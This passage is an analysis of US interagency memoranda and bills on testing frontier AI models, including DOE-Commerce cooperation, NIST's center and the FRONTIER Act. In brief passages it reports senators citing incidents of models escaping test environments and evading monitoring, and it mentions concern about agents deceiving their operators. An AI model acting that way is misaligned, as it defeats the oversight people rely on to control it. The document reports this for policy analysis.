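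The same two departments did worse on their Deal Team Initiative, a joint program to support companies seeking opportunities overseas. They had described their roles in broad terms in diplomatic cables, with no method for keeping the cables up to date. GAO warned that the guidance could become outdated, and both departments agreed to its recommendation. A good memorandum does not guarantee good instructions for the people who do the daily work, even when the departments and the general subject are the same. GAO's favorable assessment of the memorandum also does not establish that American companies won more contracts.

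A stronger claim of success comes from drug enforcement. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) both investigate drug smuggling, so an agent of one can easily pursue a suspect who is already working with the other. The Simons Center's *Special Reports and Publications*, a reading list on interagency cooperation, includes a 2011 GAO audit of their agreement. GAO concluded in the title that the agreement "Has Helped to Ensure Better Coordination of Drug Investigations."

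That is a judgment about what the agencies did, and "better" implies a comparison with earlier years. It doesn't prove that the agreement caused the improvement, because new managers or priorities could have had the same effect. The subject of the agreement probably helped too. When two investigations collide, agents of both agencies may be in danger, so each agency has a reason to check with the other even if no one can force it to. An agency has less to gain from lending another agency its supercomputer.

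The record in financial regulation is less encouraging. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and other securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and many other derivatives, and some products fall near the border between them. The agencies signed memoranda in 2008, 2018 and March 2026. In announcing the newest one, the SEC (2026) said that decades of "regulatory turf wars," duplicate registrations and conflicting rules had driven business abroad. Its chairman called the memorandum "updated," according to XBRL US (2026), a nonprofit that works on financial reporting standards. He promised common definitions, coordinated oversight and secure data sharing.

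By the SEC's own account, the earlier memoranda did not solve the problem, though an agency announcing a new agreement has an interest in making the past look bad. Some of the friction also comes from the statutes that divide the two agencies' work. A drafter should therefore find out whether a disagreement comes from poor communication, which a memorandum can help with, or from the law, which only Congress can change.

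### Why a full score does not predict success

The evidence behind GAO's checklist is weaker than readers might assume from its tidy format. For the 2023 edition, GAO found 224 of its own reports from fiscal years 2018 to 2022 and analyzed 58 of them. One analyst classified each report and a second checked the result. GAO also interviewed nine subject specialists and six senior executives who had won a presidential award, and asked the executives to validate and update the practices it had published in 2012. The IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Key Features of Cross-Agency Collaborative Mechanisms* reports that the 2012 list came from more than 300 earlier GAO reports and interviews with experts.

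This method is partly circular. GAO grades agencies against its practices, and some of the reports it searched for were ones where it had already done so. An agency that ignored the practices but cooperated well might get a poor grade. GAO's 2014 report on interagency groups, also titled *Managing for Results*, has a related problem. GAO picked four groups that met its practices and studied what had made them successful, but it didn't look at groups that had met the practices and failed.

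GAO has published many examples of successful and unsuccessful memoranda, but it has not counted how many in each group name a lead agency. Both counts are needed to judge whether naming one is associated with success. If 40 out of 50 successful memoranda named a lead agency, and 40 out of 50 unsuccessful ones did too, the figures would not be evidence for naming one.

The audited agreements are not a random sample either. GAO often works at the request of Congress, whose members tend to ask about subjects that are new, expensive or in trouble. GAO may never audit agreements that work smoothly or that everybody has forgotten, so these audits can't show what share of federal memoranda succeed.

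The checklist is more useful for finding weaknesses in a memorandum than for predicting its success. If a memorandum doesn't specify who answers requests, a reader can see without a controlled study that requests might go unanswered. But a memorandum that covers all eight questions can still fail because an agency's priorities change or its money runs out.

### Why agencies overlap in the first place

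The best-known argument against replacing memoranda with a single agency for each subject comes from two law professors, Freeman and Rossi (2012). In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, they argue that Congress often gives several agencies overlapping or fragmented powers, that these arrangements are hard to undo, and that merging agencies or abolishing some of their functions would not solve the resulting problems.

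The meat agreement shows that reassigning responsibility would move the boundary between agencies, not remove it. Congress could give all cell-cultured meat to USDA, but USDA would then need experts on cell cultures, and the FDA would still regulate other products that companies make with similar methods. Likewise, if Congress moved the center to DOE, the center would be closer to the weapons laboratories but would have to coordinate with the measurement scientists who stayed at NIST.

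Freeman and Rossi therefore concentrate on managing the overlap. Congress can require one agency to consult another. Agencies can also sign formal agreements or make policy jointly, as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Transportation did in 2010 with rules on cars' emissions and fuel economy. Freeman was a White House counselor on energy and climate in 2009 and 2010, and Freeman and Rossi (2012) disclose that she worked on several of the initiatives they discuss. They relied only on public documents for these, but her role is still worth keeping in mind.

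Freeman and Rossi adapted their article into a report for ACUS, which used it for Recommendation 2012-5, one of five in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2012). ACUS considered White House supervision and new laws from Congress, but confined itself to "relatively modest" steps that agencies could take on their own. Agencies could write policies on coordination, share what had worked, adopt standard procedures for memoranda, and evaluate some of their joint efforts afterwards. The report also proposed tracking the outcomes and costs.

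Agencies do not seem to have adopted much of this as standard practice. Fourteen years later, ACUS found still no uniform framework for negotiating memoranda or monitoring how agencies carry them out. Research on the subject also remains cheap. ACUS budgeted at most $25,000 in fees for the consultants who studied hundreds of agreements for the 2026 recommendation.

### The case for memoranda

Memoranda are popular with agencies because they are quick. Two agencies can sign one without waiting for Congress, and ACUS notes that agencies generally have broad discretion over whether to make an agreement and what form it takes. That is an advantage in a fast-moving field. But signing quickly does not guarantee that the joint work will go quickly, because agencies that put off difficult questions to get the document signed will have to answer them later, perhaps in the middle of an urgent test.

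Memoranda are also easy to change. If a partner develops a new skill or a new threat appears, the agencies can rewrite the agreement themselves. But someone has to remember to update it, and the State and Commerce cables show how a flexible arrangement can become outdated. Setting a fixed review date solves most of this problem with almost no effort.

The strongest argument for a memorandum is that it lets specialists from different agencies work together while each stays in their own agency. Overlap between agencies can be wasteful, but it also means that several groups of specialists know something about the same problem. A nuclear scientist, for example, can help judge a model's answers without becoming a NIST employee. The drawback is that her own agency still decides how she spends her time.

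### The case against, and the replies

The obvious objection to memoranda is weak enforcement, since an agency that breaks its word rarely faces legal consequences, as the legal position of the 2024 memorandum illustrates. Supporters can reply that agencies deal with each other for years and so have reasons to keep their promises, and the DEA and ICE agreement fits that view. Managers can also create pressure inside their own agency. USDA wrote the laboratory transfer into performance standards, which gave the responsible officials a personal reason to finish it. Agencies that sign an AI memorandum could similarly make timely answers to their partner part of their coordinator's annual review.

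Convenience is a weak reason to keep a memorandum secret. ACUS found that memoranda vary in detail and in whether they are public. If agencies decide privately who handles a company's application, the company may not know which agency to ask, and Congress may not know which to hold responsible. The usual argument for secrecy is that some agreements would reveal how the government investigates criminals or protects military secrets. ACUS recommends publishing any agreement that affects members of the public unless disclosure would harm interests of that kind even after redaction. That is a sensible standard for AI. Agencies can publish the division of work and the coordinators' names, and keep the details of a classified test in a separate annex.

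The most serious objection is that agencies can use agreements to get around limits that Congress set. *Pooling Powers* (Renan 2015) uses the term "pooling" for the executive branch's practice of combining the legal powers and resources of several agencies to do something that none of them could do alone. Pooling lets the executive rearrange these powers and resources after Congress has designed each agency, which weakens the control over the bureaucracy that legal scholars often assume Congress gets from that design.

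Suppose Congress lets one agency inspect factories but gives it no chemists, while another agency has excellent chemists but no right to enter a factory. A memorandum cannot give the second agency the power to inspect. But if its chemists advise the inspectors on every visit, the two agencies can do much more together than either could before, and each may still comply with the letter of its own law. Congress may never have considered this combination and might welcome it, or it may have deliberately kept the chemists out after companies objected to sharing their formulas with them.

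Renan thinks pooling can be a good answer when agencies work in isolation on problems that cross their boundaries, but she worries that courts police these arrangements unevenly. Congress can still pass a law or withhold money if it dislikes the result, but it has to find out about the arrangement first. This defense of memoranda is more convincing when agencies publish them and cite a statute for each task.

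The Department of Education is a current example of this worry. In March 2025, President Trump ordered its secretary to prepare to close the department, which only Congress can abolish. By June 2026, the department had signed 14 agreements with other agencies in a year, including a partnership on special education with the Department of Health and Human Services, according to the New Jersey School Boards Association (NJSBA, 2026). These are interagency agreements, not memoranda of understanding, and the legality of each depends on its terms and underlying statutes. But they show how a series of separate agreements can change what a department does without Congress voting to close it.

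Congress could respond by ordering agencies to coordinate on terms it sets. GAO took a step in this direction in 2025 by asking Congress to require interagency groups to write collaboration plans that follow GAO's leading practices (IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2025). Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that statutory orders to coordinate can make it less clear who in the executive branch answers for the result, and may give agencies some independence from the president. Shah's preferred safeguard is to keep the president involved, ideally before coordination begins.

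## What the AI memoranda have produced since 2024

The memorandum between DOE and Commerce took effect on 22 August 2024, long enough ago for outsiders to compare its promises with what the two departments have made public. Most of these promises are, in legal terms, only intentions.

The table covers the main ones. "Kept" means public evidence shows a department doing the task, for whatever reason. "Not shown" means there seems to be no public evidence of this, though a department may still have done the task.

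| Who | Promise | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Announce the memorandum within 30 days of signing | Press releases on 30 October 2024, 69 days after the last signature | Late |
| Both | Maintain a website on the memorandum and the joint work | DOE's site has the text, but neither department seems to have a page on joint work | Kept in part |
| Both | Describe each other as partners online | Both press releases; DOE's page on the TRAINS Taskforce | Kept |
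| Both | Hold a coordinators' meeting at least once a year | None | Not shown |
| Both | Work together on evaluations | DOE belongs to the taskforce, but neither department seems to have named a joint evaluation | Not shown |
| DOE | Lead nuclear and radiological evaluations | NNSA's tests of Anthropic's Claude, April 2024 to February 2025 | Kept, for one developer |
| DOE | Perform chemical and biological evaluations | None | Not shown |
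| DOE | Brief cleared Commerce staff on classified results | None | Not shown |
| DOE | Try to meet Commerce's requests for computer time | None from either department | Not shown |
| DOE | Write versions of NIST's risk framework for its own fields | None | Not shown |
| Commerce | Lead unclassified evaluations | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Kept |
| Commerce | Negotiate access to models for both departments | Company agreements of May 2026, which admit evaluators from other agencies | Kept |
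| Commerce | Write guidelines on differential privacy | Final version in March 2025 | Kept |
| Commerce | Research privacy-enhancing technologies | The center's agreement with OpenMined, March 2026 | Kept |
| Commerce | Continue research on evaluation and AI risk | NIST reports on the statistics of evaluation and on monitoring | Kept |
| Commerce | Put DOE in touch with foreign governments and outside evaluators | None | Not shown |

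Seven of the sixteen promises count as kept, and one department could have kept each of them without the other's help. Of the seven marked "not shown," five require the departments to deal with each other directly, through meetings, joint tests, briefings, computer time or introductions. The public evidence is therefore weakest for cooperation, which is the main reason to have a memorandum.

The departments may have delayed their announcement to wait for the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came out six days before the press releases. Executive Gov's *Energy, Commerce Departments Partner on R&D for Safe AI Use* reported that DOE's announcement cited the center's new role under that directive as a hub for AI safety work. The delay probably did little harm, because the departments could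 start work without a press release.

The gap on the center's website has lasted longer. In June 2026, the center's news list on NIST's site included the agreements with GSA and OpenMined but apparently not the one with DOE.

An agency can also keep a promise without solving the underlying problem. For example, the memorandum put Commerce in the lead on autonomy. Two years later, Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. He pointed out that a test may record that an agent booked the correct flight but miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

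In July 2026 Transformer found that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both listed several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute, but none by the center. The center may have found fewer or reported its findings privately. Anthropic had credited government testers from both countries in 2025, so the center's work had produced results at least once.

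### Where the public record is silent

Some of these gaps in the public record are easy to explain. DOE would not announce that it had briefed a Commerce official on a classified test of a model's knowledge of nerve agents. The promise to brief also applies only "as necessary and appropriate," so DOE could have kept it without holding a single briefing. DOE has not broken its promise on computer time if the center never asked for any.

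Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the missing versions of NIST's risk framework. The framework is a public guide, and a version for scientific AI would be useful mainly if other people could read it. DOE might have good reasons to restrict a version on chemical or nuclear threats, but it could still announce that one exists. The coordinators should also have met at least twice by now, and the departments could publish the meeting dates without revealing what anyone discussed.

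*Under the NIST, the DOE and DOC Partner to Strengthen AI Safety* (Werner, 2024), a blog post updated in September 2025, claims that the departments had begun to deliver shared testbeds, draft privacy guidance and joint red-teaming exercises. If that is true, at least two of the "not shown" verdicts should change. But NIST had already finished its differential privacy guidelines six months before the update, so the reference to a draft is either out of date or about some other document. The post is a reason to ask the departments about testbeds and exercises, but it doesn't prove that either exists.

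An outsider who wants better evidence could request records under the Freedom of Information Act. These could include the written notices that the memorandum requires when a department changes its coordinator or a coordinator delegates a task, as well as the dates of meetings and the number of requests for computer time. Agencies can withhold classified material, but that number is unlikely to be classified. Congressional committees and GAO can also ask about the classified tests themselves.

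### How much is due to the memorandum

Even the promises that were kept are hard to credit to the memorandum, because work on several of them began before it existed. NNSA started testing Claude in April 2024, four months before the memorandum took effect. NIST published a draft of its differential privacy guidelines in December 2023, and President Biden's order already required it to finish them. NIST announced the center's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic a week after Commerce signed the memorandum, so they were almost certainly under negotiation before the signing.

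Later work has several possible causes too. The October 2024 directive ordered DOE and the center to run tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce gave them a place to meet. DOE announced the taskforce (U.S. Department of Energy, 2024) three weeks after the memorandum was announced. If a DOE scientist helped the center with a test that winter, she could have been carrying out the memorandum, the directive, the taskforce's plans or all three.

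The most plausible real effect of the AI memoranda is the access that other agencies gained under the May 2026 company agreements. The memorandum had called for Commerce to negotiate on DOE's behalf, and the new terms are roughly consistent with that. But NIST says evaluators from those agencies give feedback through the taskforce, and the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan also shaped the agreements.

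The White House order on frontier models is a more obvious cause of the classified cyber tests since June 2026 than the memorandum between DOE and Commerce. Under that order, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the government asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to certain models before the developers release them to trusted partners. The director of the NSA sets the standard for choosing those models and decides which ones meet it, and none of this required the memorandum.

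To estimate the memorandum's effect, the departments would have to know what they would have done without it. A simple log of requests and their outcomes would help. Suppose DOE met three of the center's ten requests for computer time in the year before the memorandum, and nine of twelve in the year after. If the coordinators named in the memorandum handled all twelve, the increase from 30% to 75% would be fairly good evidence that the arrangement helped. The evidence would be weaker if DOE had also opened a new supercomputer that year. The departments can no longer easily reconstruct a baseline for 2024, but they could start a log before signing a successor memorandum.

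### The two newer memoranda

Neither the center nor GSA seems to have published any of the promised guidelines or checklists since March 2026. The verdict is "not shown" because agencies could be using results from the center's hands-on tests privately on USAi.

NIST's reports on evaluation statistics and on monitoring would be useful to GSA's partner agencies, but they are not results of the memorandum because they appeared before it. In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that supplies exclusive data for grading how models perform in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). GSA could use such a service, but the launch alone does not show that it does. GSA also presented its work with the center as support for the AI Action Plan, which had called for better evaluation in government eight months before the agreement. Any future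 checklist could therefore stem from the plan as well as the memorandum.

NIST and DOE's Office of Science announced their memorandum in August 2026, and a few months is too short to judge joint scientific research. The two MITRE projects that NIST announced with it could succeed without showing that NIST and the Office of Science had coordinated. A shared dataset or a joint experiment in biotechnology or quantum science would be better evidence of coordination.

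### Turnover at the center

The center became much less stable while the agreements were in effect. Elizabeth Kelly, Commerce's coordinator in the 2024 memorandum, no longer runs it, and neither department seems to have announced new coordinators. The memorandum identifies each coordinator by name and office, so it is unclear whether Kelly's role passes to the next director unless Commerce gave DOE written notice of a change. A new agreement could avoid this problem by giving the role to "the director or acting director."

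In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the center's director. Transformer reported that this was partly due to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman then became acting director while continuing to lead NIST. He had just arrived from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director on 6 July. In early November the center still had no permanent director.

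NIST's director signed the 2024 memorandum for Commerce, and the center's director was Commerce's coordinator. Raman now holds both jobs, so he is also the coordinator if that role stayed with the center's director. A DOE official who can't get an answer from the coordinator would normally appeal to NIST's director, but that would also be Raman. The arrangement could speed up decisions if he has time to make them, because he can commit NIST's staff without asking a superior there.

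The turnover affects GSA as well. Two directors left the center between March, when GSA signed its agreement, and the end of July. Staff below the director can keep a project going, and Transformer's sources said in July that testing and research were continuing. But new joint work is harder to start when nobody knows how long the person approving it will stay.

### The halt to published assessments

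The public record also shrank in 2026. In May the Department of Commerce removed, without explanation, a section of its website that described the testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. The removal does not mean the agreements ended. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models. One of the last it published was its April evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model (one that anyone can download and run).

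Accounts differ on how far the halt goes. Transformer says the center has stopped issuing reports on models, while the Associated Press says more broadly that it has stopped publishing its research. The difference matters to GSA because a checklist for purchasing officers is not an assessment of a model. The center could still publish the checklist if Transformer is right, but perhaps not if the Associated Press is.

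Partners can still publish results, as Scale did in October when it released DualChem, but they decide what to publish. The memoranda do not prevent the center from sharing unpublished assessments with DOE or GSA, subject to its agreements with developers.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, even though the center tests OpenAI's models. The White House finalized its own framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not released the text. Repeating the audit above next year will therefore probably produce more "not shown" verdicts, even if the agencies do as much work as before.

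### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, around the time the White House removed Burns, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown why the center's leaders should be closer to decisions on AI.

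The Associated Press story of 8 November describes a looser arrangement, in which the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe the same arrangement at different stages. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

Critics fear that political deference to the technology industry will influence the center's findings on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice worries that treating model safety as a national security matter will increase secrecy and push aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

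Others expect the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. That is plausible, since it has only $10 million a year and played a minor part in the decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's models. The British institute also has close ties to the prime minister, whom its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises on AI. Transformer considers the institute more influential across government than the center. But AI companies still publish the vulnerabilities it finds, so outsiders can check some of its work.

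The center's position inside Commerce had not protected it from the White House, which removed Burns before any officials moved. The critics therefore have a stronger point about publication. If the center published its assessments, readers could compare them with what the administration said and did. While the halt continues, readers would find it hard to detect a softened finding or an honest one that changed a decision.

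DOE and GSA now need to know who can make commitments for the center. The memoranda have not changed, but a DOE official who wants access to a model may need approval from someone at the White House who had no part in writing them. That could slow a routine request but help with an urgent one, because the White House can press both departments to act.

The center's place in later plans is uncertain. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration's AI task force met companies that had signed the voluntary White House accord on AI. The companies agreed that by the end of the month they would form internal teams and hire outside auditors to monitor model safety. The article does not mention the center. A month earlier, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had asked what role government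 testing would play if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hired outside evaluators. The answer matters to DOE, which relies partly on the center's agreements for access to those companies' models.

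## Ordering the work by statute

DOE and Commerce could stop cooperating on AI tests at any time without breaking any law. Congress could remove that choice by ordering them to sign a memorandum. It could also give the center a legal basis and a larger budget, or put duties on AI developers, whom an agreement between agencies cannot bind. Members of Congress have introduced bills of each kind since 2023, but none seems to have become law by early December 2026.

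### Orders to sign a memorandum

Congress has previously ordered agencies to sign MOUs, including the 2005 MOU on DOE's contracts with small businesses. But it is much easier to specify in advance how to count contracts than how to test a new technology.

Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, has twice proposed such a requirement for AI. He introduced the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2023* (2023) on 30 October 2023, the day President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The bill would have required NIST to set up AI testbeds, which it was already allowed to do, and required the secretaries of Commerce and Energy to sign an MOU on coordinating the work.

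Luján reintroduced the bill in May 2025 as S. 1633, the U.S. Senate's *TEST AI Act of 2025* (2025). The new version adds deadlines, a pilot program, a working group and a report to Congress. The table compares both bills with what the departments agreed to in 2024 without either bill.

| Subject | 2023 bill | 2025 bill | 2024 memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing an MOU | Required, no deadline | Required within 180 days | Done |
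| Access to DOE's staff and facilities | For NIST and other agencies, as necessary | The same, but the Secretary of Energy decides what is necessary | DOE's best effort on Commerce's requests for computer time; some laboratory staff |
| Testbeds | Required, including a classified one if necessary | Required within two years, for AI that agencies use | Planned, no deadline |
| Weapons risks | Safeguards against misuse of AI to spread weapons of mass destruction | Not mentioned | Evaluations for nuclear, chemical and biological threats |
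| Yearly assessment of misuse | Required | None | None |
| Outside advice | Companies and universities help with testbeds | Working group of up to ten people, including some from companies and universities | No joint advisory group |
| Published strategy for measurement standards | None | Required | None |
| Review of the MOU | None | Every two years | None before it expires in 2029 |
| Report to Congress | None | Within 180 days of completing the first testbed demonstration | None |

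The departments had therefore already agreed to the parts of the 2025 bill that needed only their consent, and their memorandum covers weapons risks that the bill omits. The bill would add requirements that agencies rarely impose on themselves, such as deadlines, outside advisers and a report to Congress.

For AI safety, the 2025 bill is in some ways a step back from the 2023 one. It would test whether testbeds can help develop standards for the AI systems that federal agencies use, so it is closer to the center's later agreement with GSA than to the DOE memorandum. Its list of qualities to measure includes reliability, security, privacy, bias and "capability". NIST could probably include some tests of dangerous knowledge under "capability", but the bill would not require it to.

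The access clause is also weaker than it looks. The MOU must be "sufficient to ensure" that NIST can use DOE's resources, but only as the Secretary of Energy thinks necessary. If NIST asked for a week on a supercomputer and the secretary decided NIST didn't need it, DOE could refuse and still comply with the law.

The bill's deadlines could leave NIST only about 95 days to develop the testbeds in line with the working group's strategy. If the departments used all the time allowed, they would sign the MOU on day 180, set up the working group on day 270 and get its strategy on day 635, but NIST must develop the testbeds within two years of enactment. The bill also authorizes no money for any of this work, and its MOU clause refers to the wrong paragraph, apparently because the reference was left over from the 2023 text.

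Courts can enforce a statutory deadline, because signing a document within 180 days is the kind of specific duty that people can sue over under the *Norton* decision. A plaintiff would still have to show that the delay harmed them, which few people could. A judge who ordered two secretaries to sign also could not make their staff communicate with each other.

### A legal basis and a budget for the center

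Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had been working on a bill to codify the center. On 4 June 2026, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much larger discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, it would authorize $100 million a year for the center in fiscal years 2027 to 2029. The center would evaluate AI systems and write voluntary guidelines.

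The draft would also require DOE, NIST and the National Science Foundation, which funds university research, to set up a testbed program where public and private laboratories could evaluate AI systems together. Congress would order the joint work but leave the details to the agencies. They would probably still sign an MOU, because they have separate budgets and would have to settle who runs and pays for each testbed.

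As a single bill, the 269-page draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the drafters split it into 11 bills instead. The House Science Committee approved its share on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), although Saxena dates the votes to July.

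The committee unanimously approved one of these bills, which would codify the center and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but did not want the amount to endanger the bill.

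The amount matters for joint work because, with more money, the center could buy what its partners won't lend. One order a month the size of the hypothetical $580,000 project would take about 70% of the center's present budget. If Congress actually provided $20 million, the share would fall to 35%, and at $100 million it would be 7%. The center could then choose tests for their importance, even if DOE had no interest in them.

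Codifying the center would make it harder to abolish, because a later president would need Congress to repeal the law. It would not necessarily protect the staff. Unless Congress limited the grounds for removal, the White House could still remove a director as abruptly as it removed Collin Burns. The House bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and three colleagues from both parties had introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. It too would codify the center, and MeriTalk reported that it would create standards and testbeds for the national laboratories. NIST would have to develop red-teaming capabilities and safeguards against AI-related chemical, biological, radiological and cyber threats. The bill would also make it easier for the government to hire technical experts, which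 would help the center because it has to borrow many of them. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but it never became law.

### Duties on AI developers

The Senate and House bills on the center would leave testing voluntary. Obernolte and Trahan put their safety rules for developers in a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and sorts them into three groups by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table.

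| Group | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model before or at release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk; pass an independent audit each year; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
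| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon in a way that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user, so the bill covers loss of control.

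A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and write the detailed rules. A verifier would have to judge whether a company has reduced a model's risks enough that its expected benefits outweigh them. That standard leaves a lot of room for argument, because a company that expects its model to cure diseases could claim that the benefits justify considerable risk.

Suppose a verifier finds that a very large developer's new model gives accurate instructions for a nerve agent, and concludes that a catastrophe could be imminent. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the verifier would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgment. A final order requires a written finding and lasts up to 90 days, unless the secretary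 makes a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. If it ignores the order, it risks a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. The maximum for most other violations of the act is $1 million.

This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the administration had instead used export controls against Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls by the end of the month, after members of Congress questioned their legal basis and a legal technology firm sued, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

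No memorandum could do any of this. But the secretary in the example would need to know within days whether the nerve agent instructions work, and most of the people who could tell are at DOE and the Pentagon. Commerce would still need an agreement on who checks such a finding, how fast, and on which classified computer. Without one, finding a chemist with the right clearance could take much of the 45 days.

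The act would also leave the government's access to models mostly unchanged. Under the summary, verifiers would have access to a company's unredacted records, but there is no mention of a duty to let the center or DOE test a model before release. The summary also includes no role for the center, which would have licensed the verifiers and received the accident reports under the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Losing those roles may help the center, since companies will probably show their weaknesses more readily to a tester that does not also license their auditors.

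MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced on 10 November 2026. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, so that it could review them for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations. Gottheimer argued that outside testers lack the capacity and the clearances to replace the government.

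If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so slow cooperation between agencies could lead to a model being released before the government had finished testing it. The hypothetical chemistry test in an earlier section took 38 days. For a test like that, the NSA would need either the extension or an agreement with DOE that reserved the experts and the computer in advance.

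### The Cantwell-Rounds letter

Cantwell and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the Senate's subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to the White House on 13 October 2026 without waiting for a bill. They addressed Jay Clayton, who leads its task force on "Super Intelligence," and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The senators cited tens of thousands of incidents under investigation in which models had escaped test environments, evaded monitoring or done other unexpected things. Their main request, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, was a "coordinated national response around standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI."

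The senators wanted the center, DOE and the national laboratories to be able to test advanced models independently for serious national security risks. Johnson (2026) reports in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that these tests would cover cyber, chemical and biological threats, as well as models' ability to escape a test environment. Universities and private testers would also take part. Johnson writes that AI companies and auditors they choose now do almost all of this testing. A month earlier, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told Congress that his group investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation and that nondisclosure agreements limited what it could discuss.

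The letter does not bind the White House, but the administration could grant much of its request without new legislation. DOE and the center already have a memorandum on testing, and the White House could tell both to set a timetable under it. More money for the center would have to come from Congress, or from another agency that lawfully pays it for work.

A week before the letter, Cantwell had published her own six-point framework for legislation, without bill text. It calls for standards from NIST and "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggested that testing for biological or nuclear weapons might need national security experts, while outside testers might have the expertise to test whether AI agents deceive their operators. Congress could write a division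 of work like that into law, but an MOU may be a better place for it because the best tester for a given risk could change within a year.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

In September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and said the pieces of the package could be combined into one bill for a December floor vote. By then none of the bills had reached the House floor. The outlook changed after Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not signed on to her changes.

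| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| TEST AI Act of 2023 | Expired with the previous Congress |
| TEST AI Act of 2025 | Introduced in May 2025; no sign of a committee vote |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Introduced in February 2026; no sign of a committee vote |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, split into 11 bills |
| House bill to codify the center | Approved by the Science Committee in June; no sign of a floor vote |
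| FRONTIER Act | In committee; Trahan has outlined a new version but had not released its text by late November |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced in November; in committee |

Any of these bills that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Congressional leaders sometimes attach smaller measures to the annual defense bill, but the AI provisions lawmakers were circulating for it in November mostly concerned chip exports to China.

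### Objections to legislating

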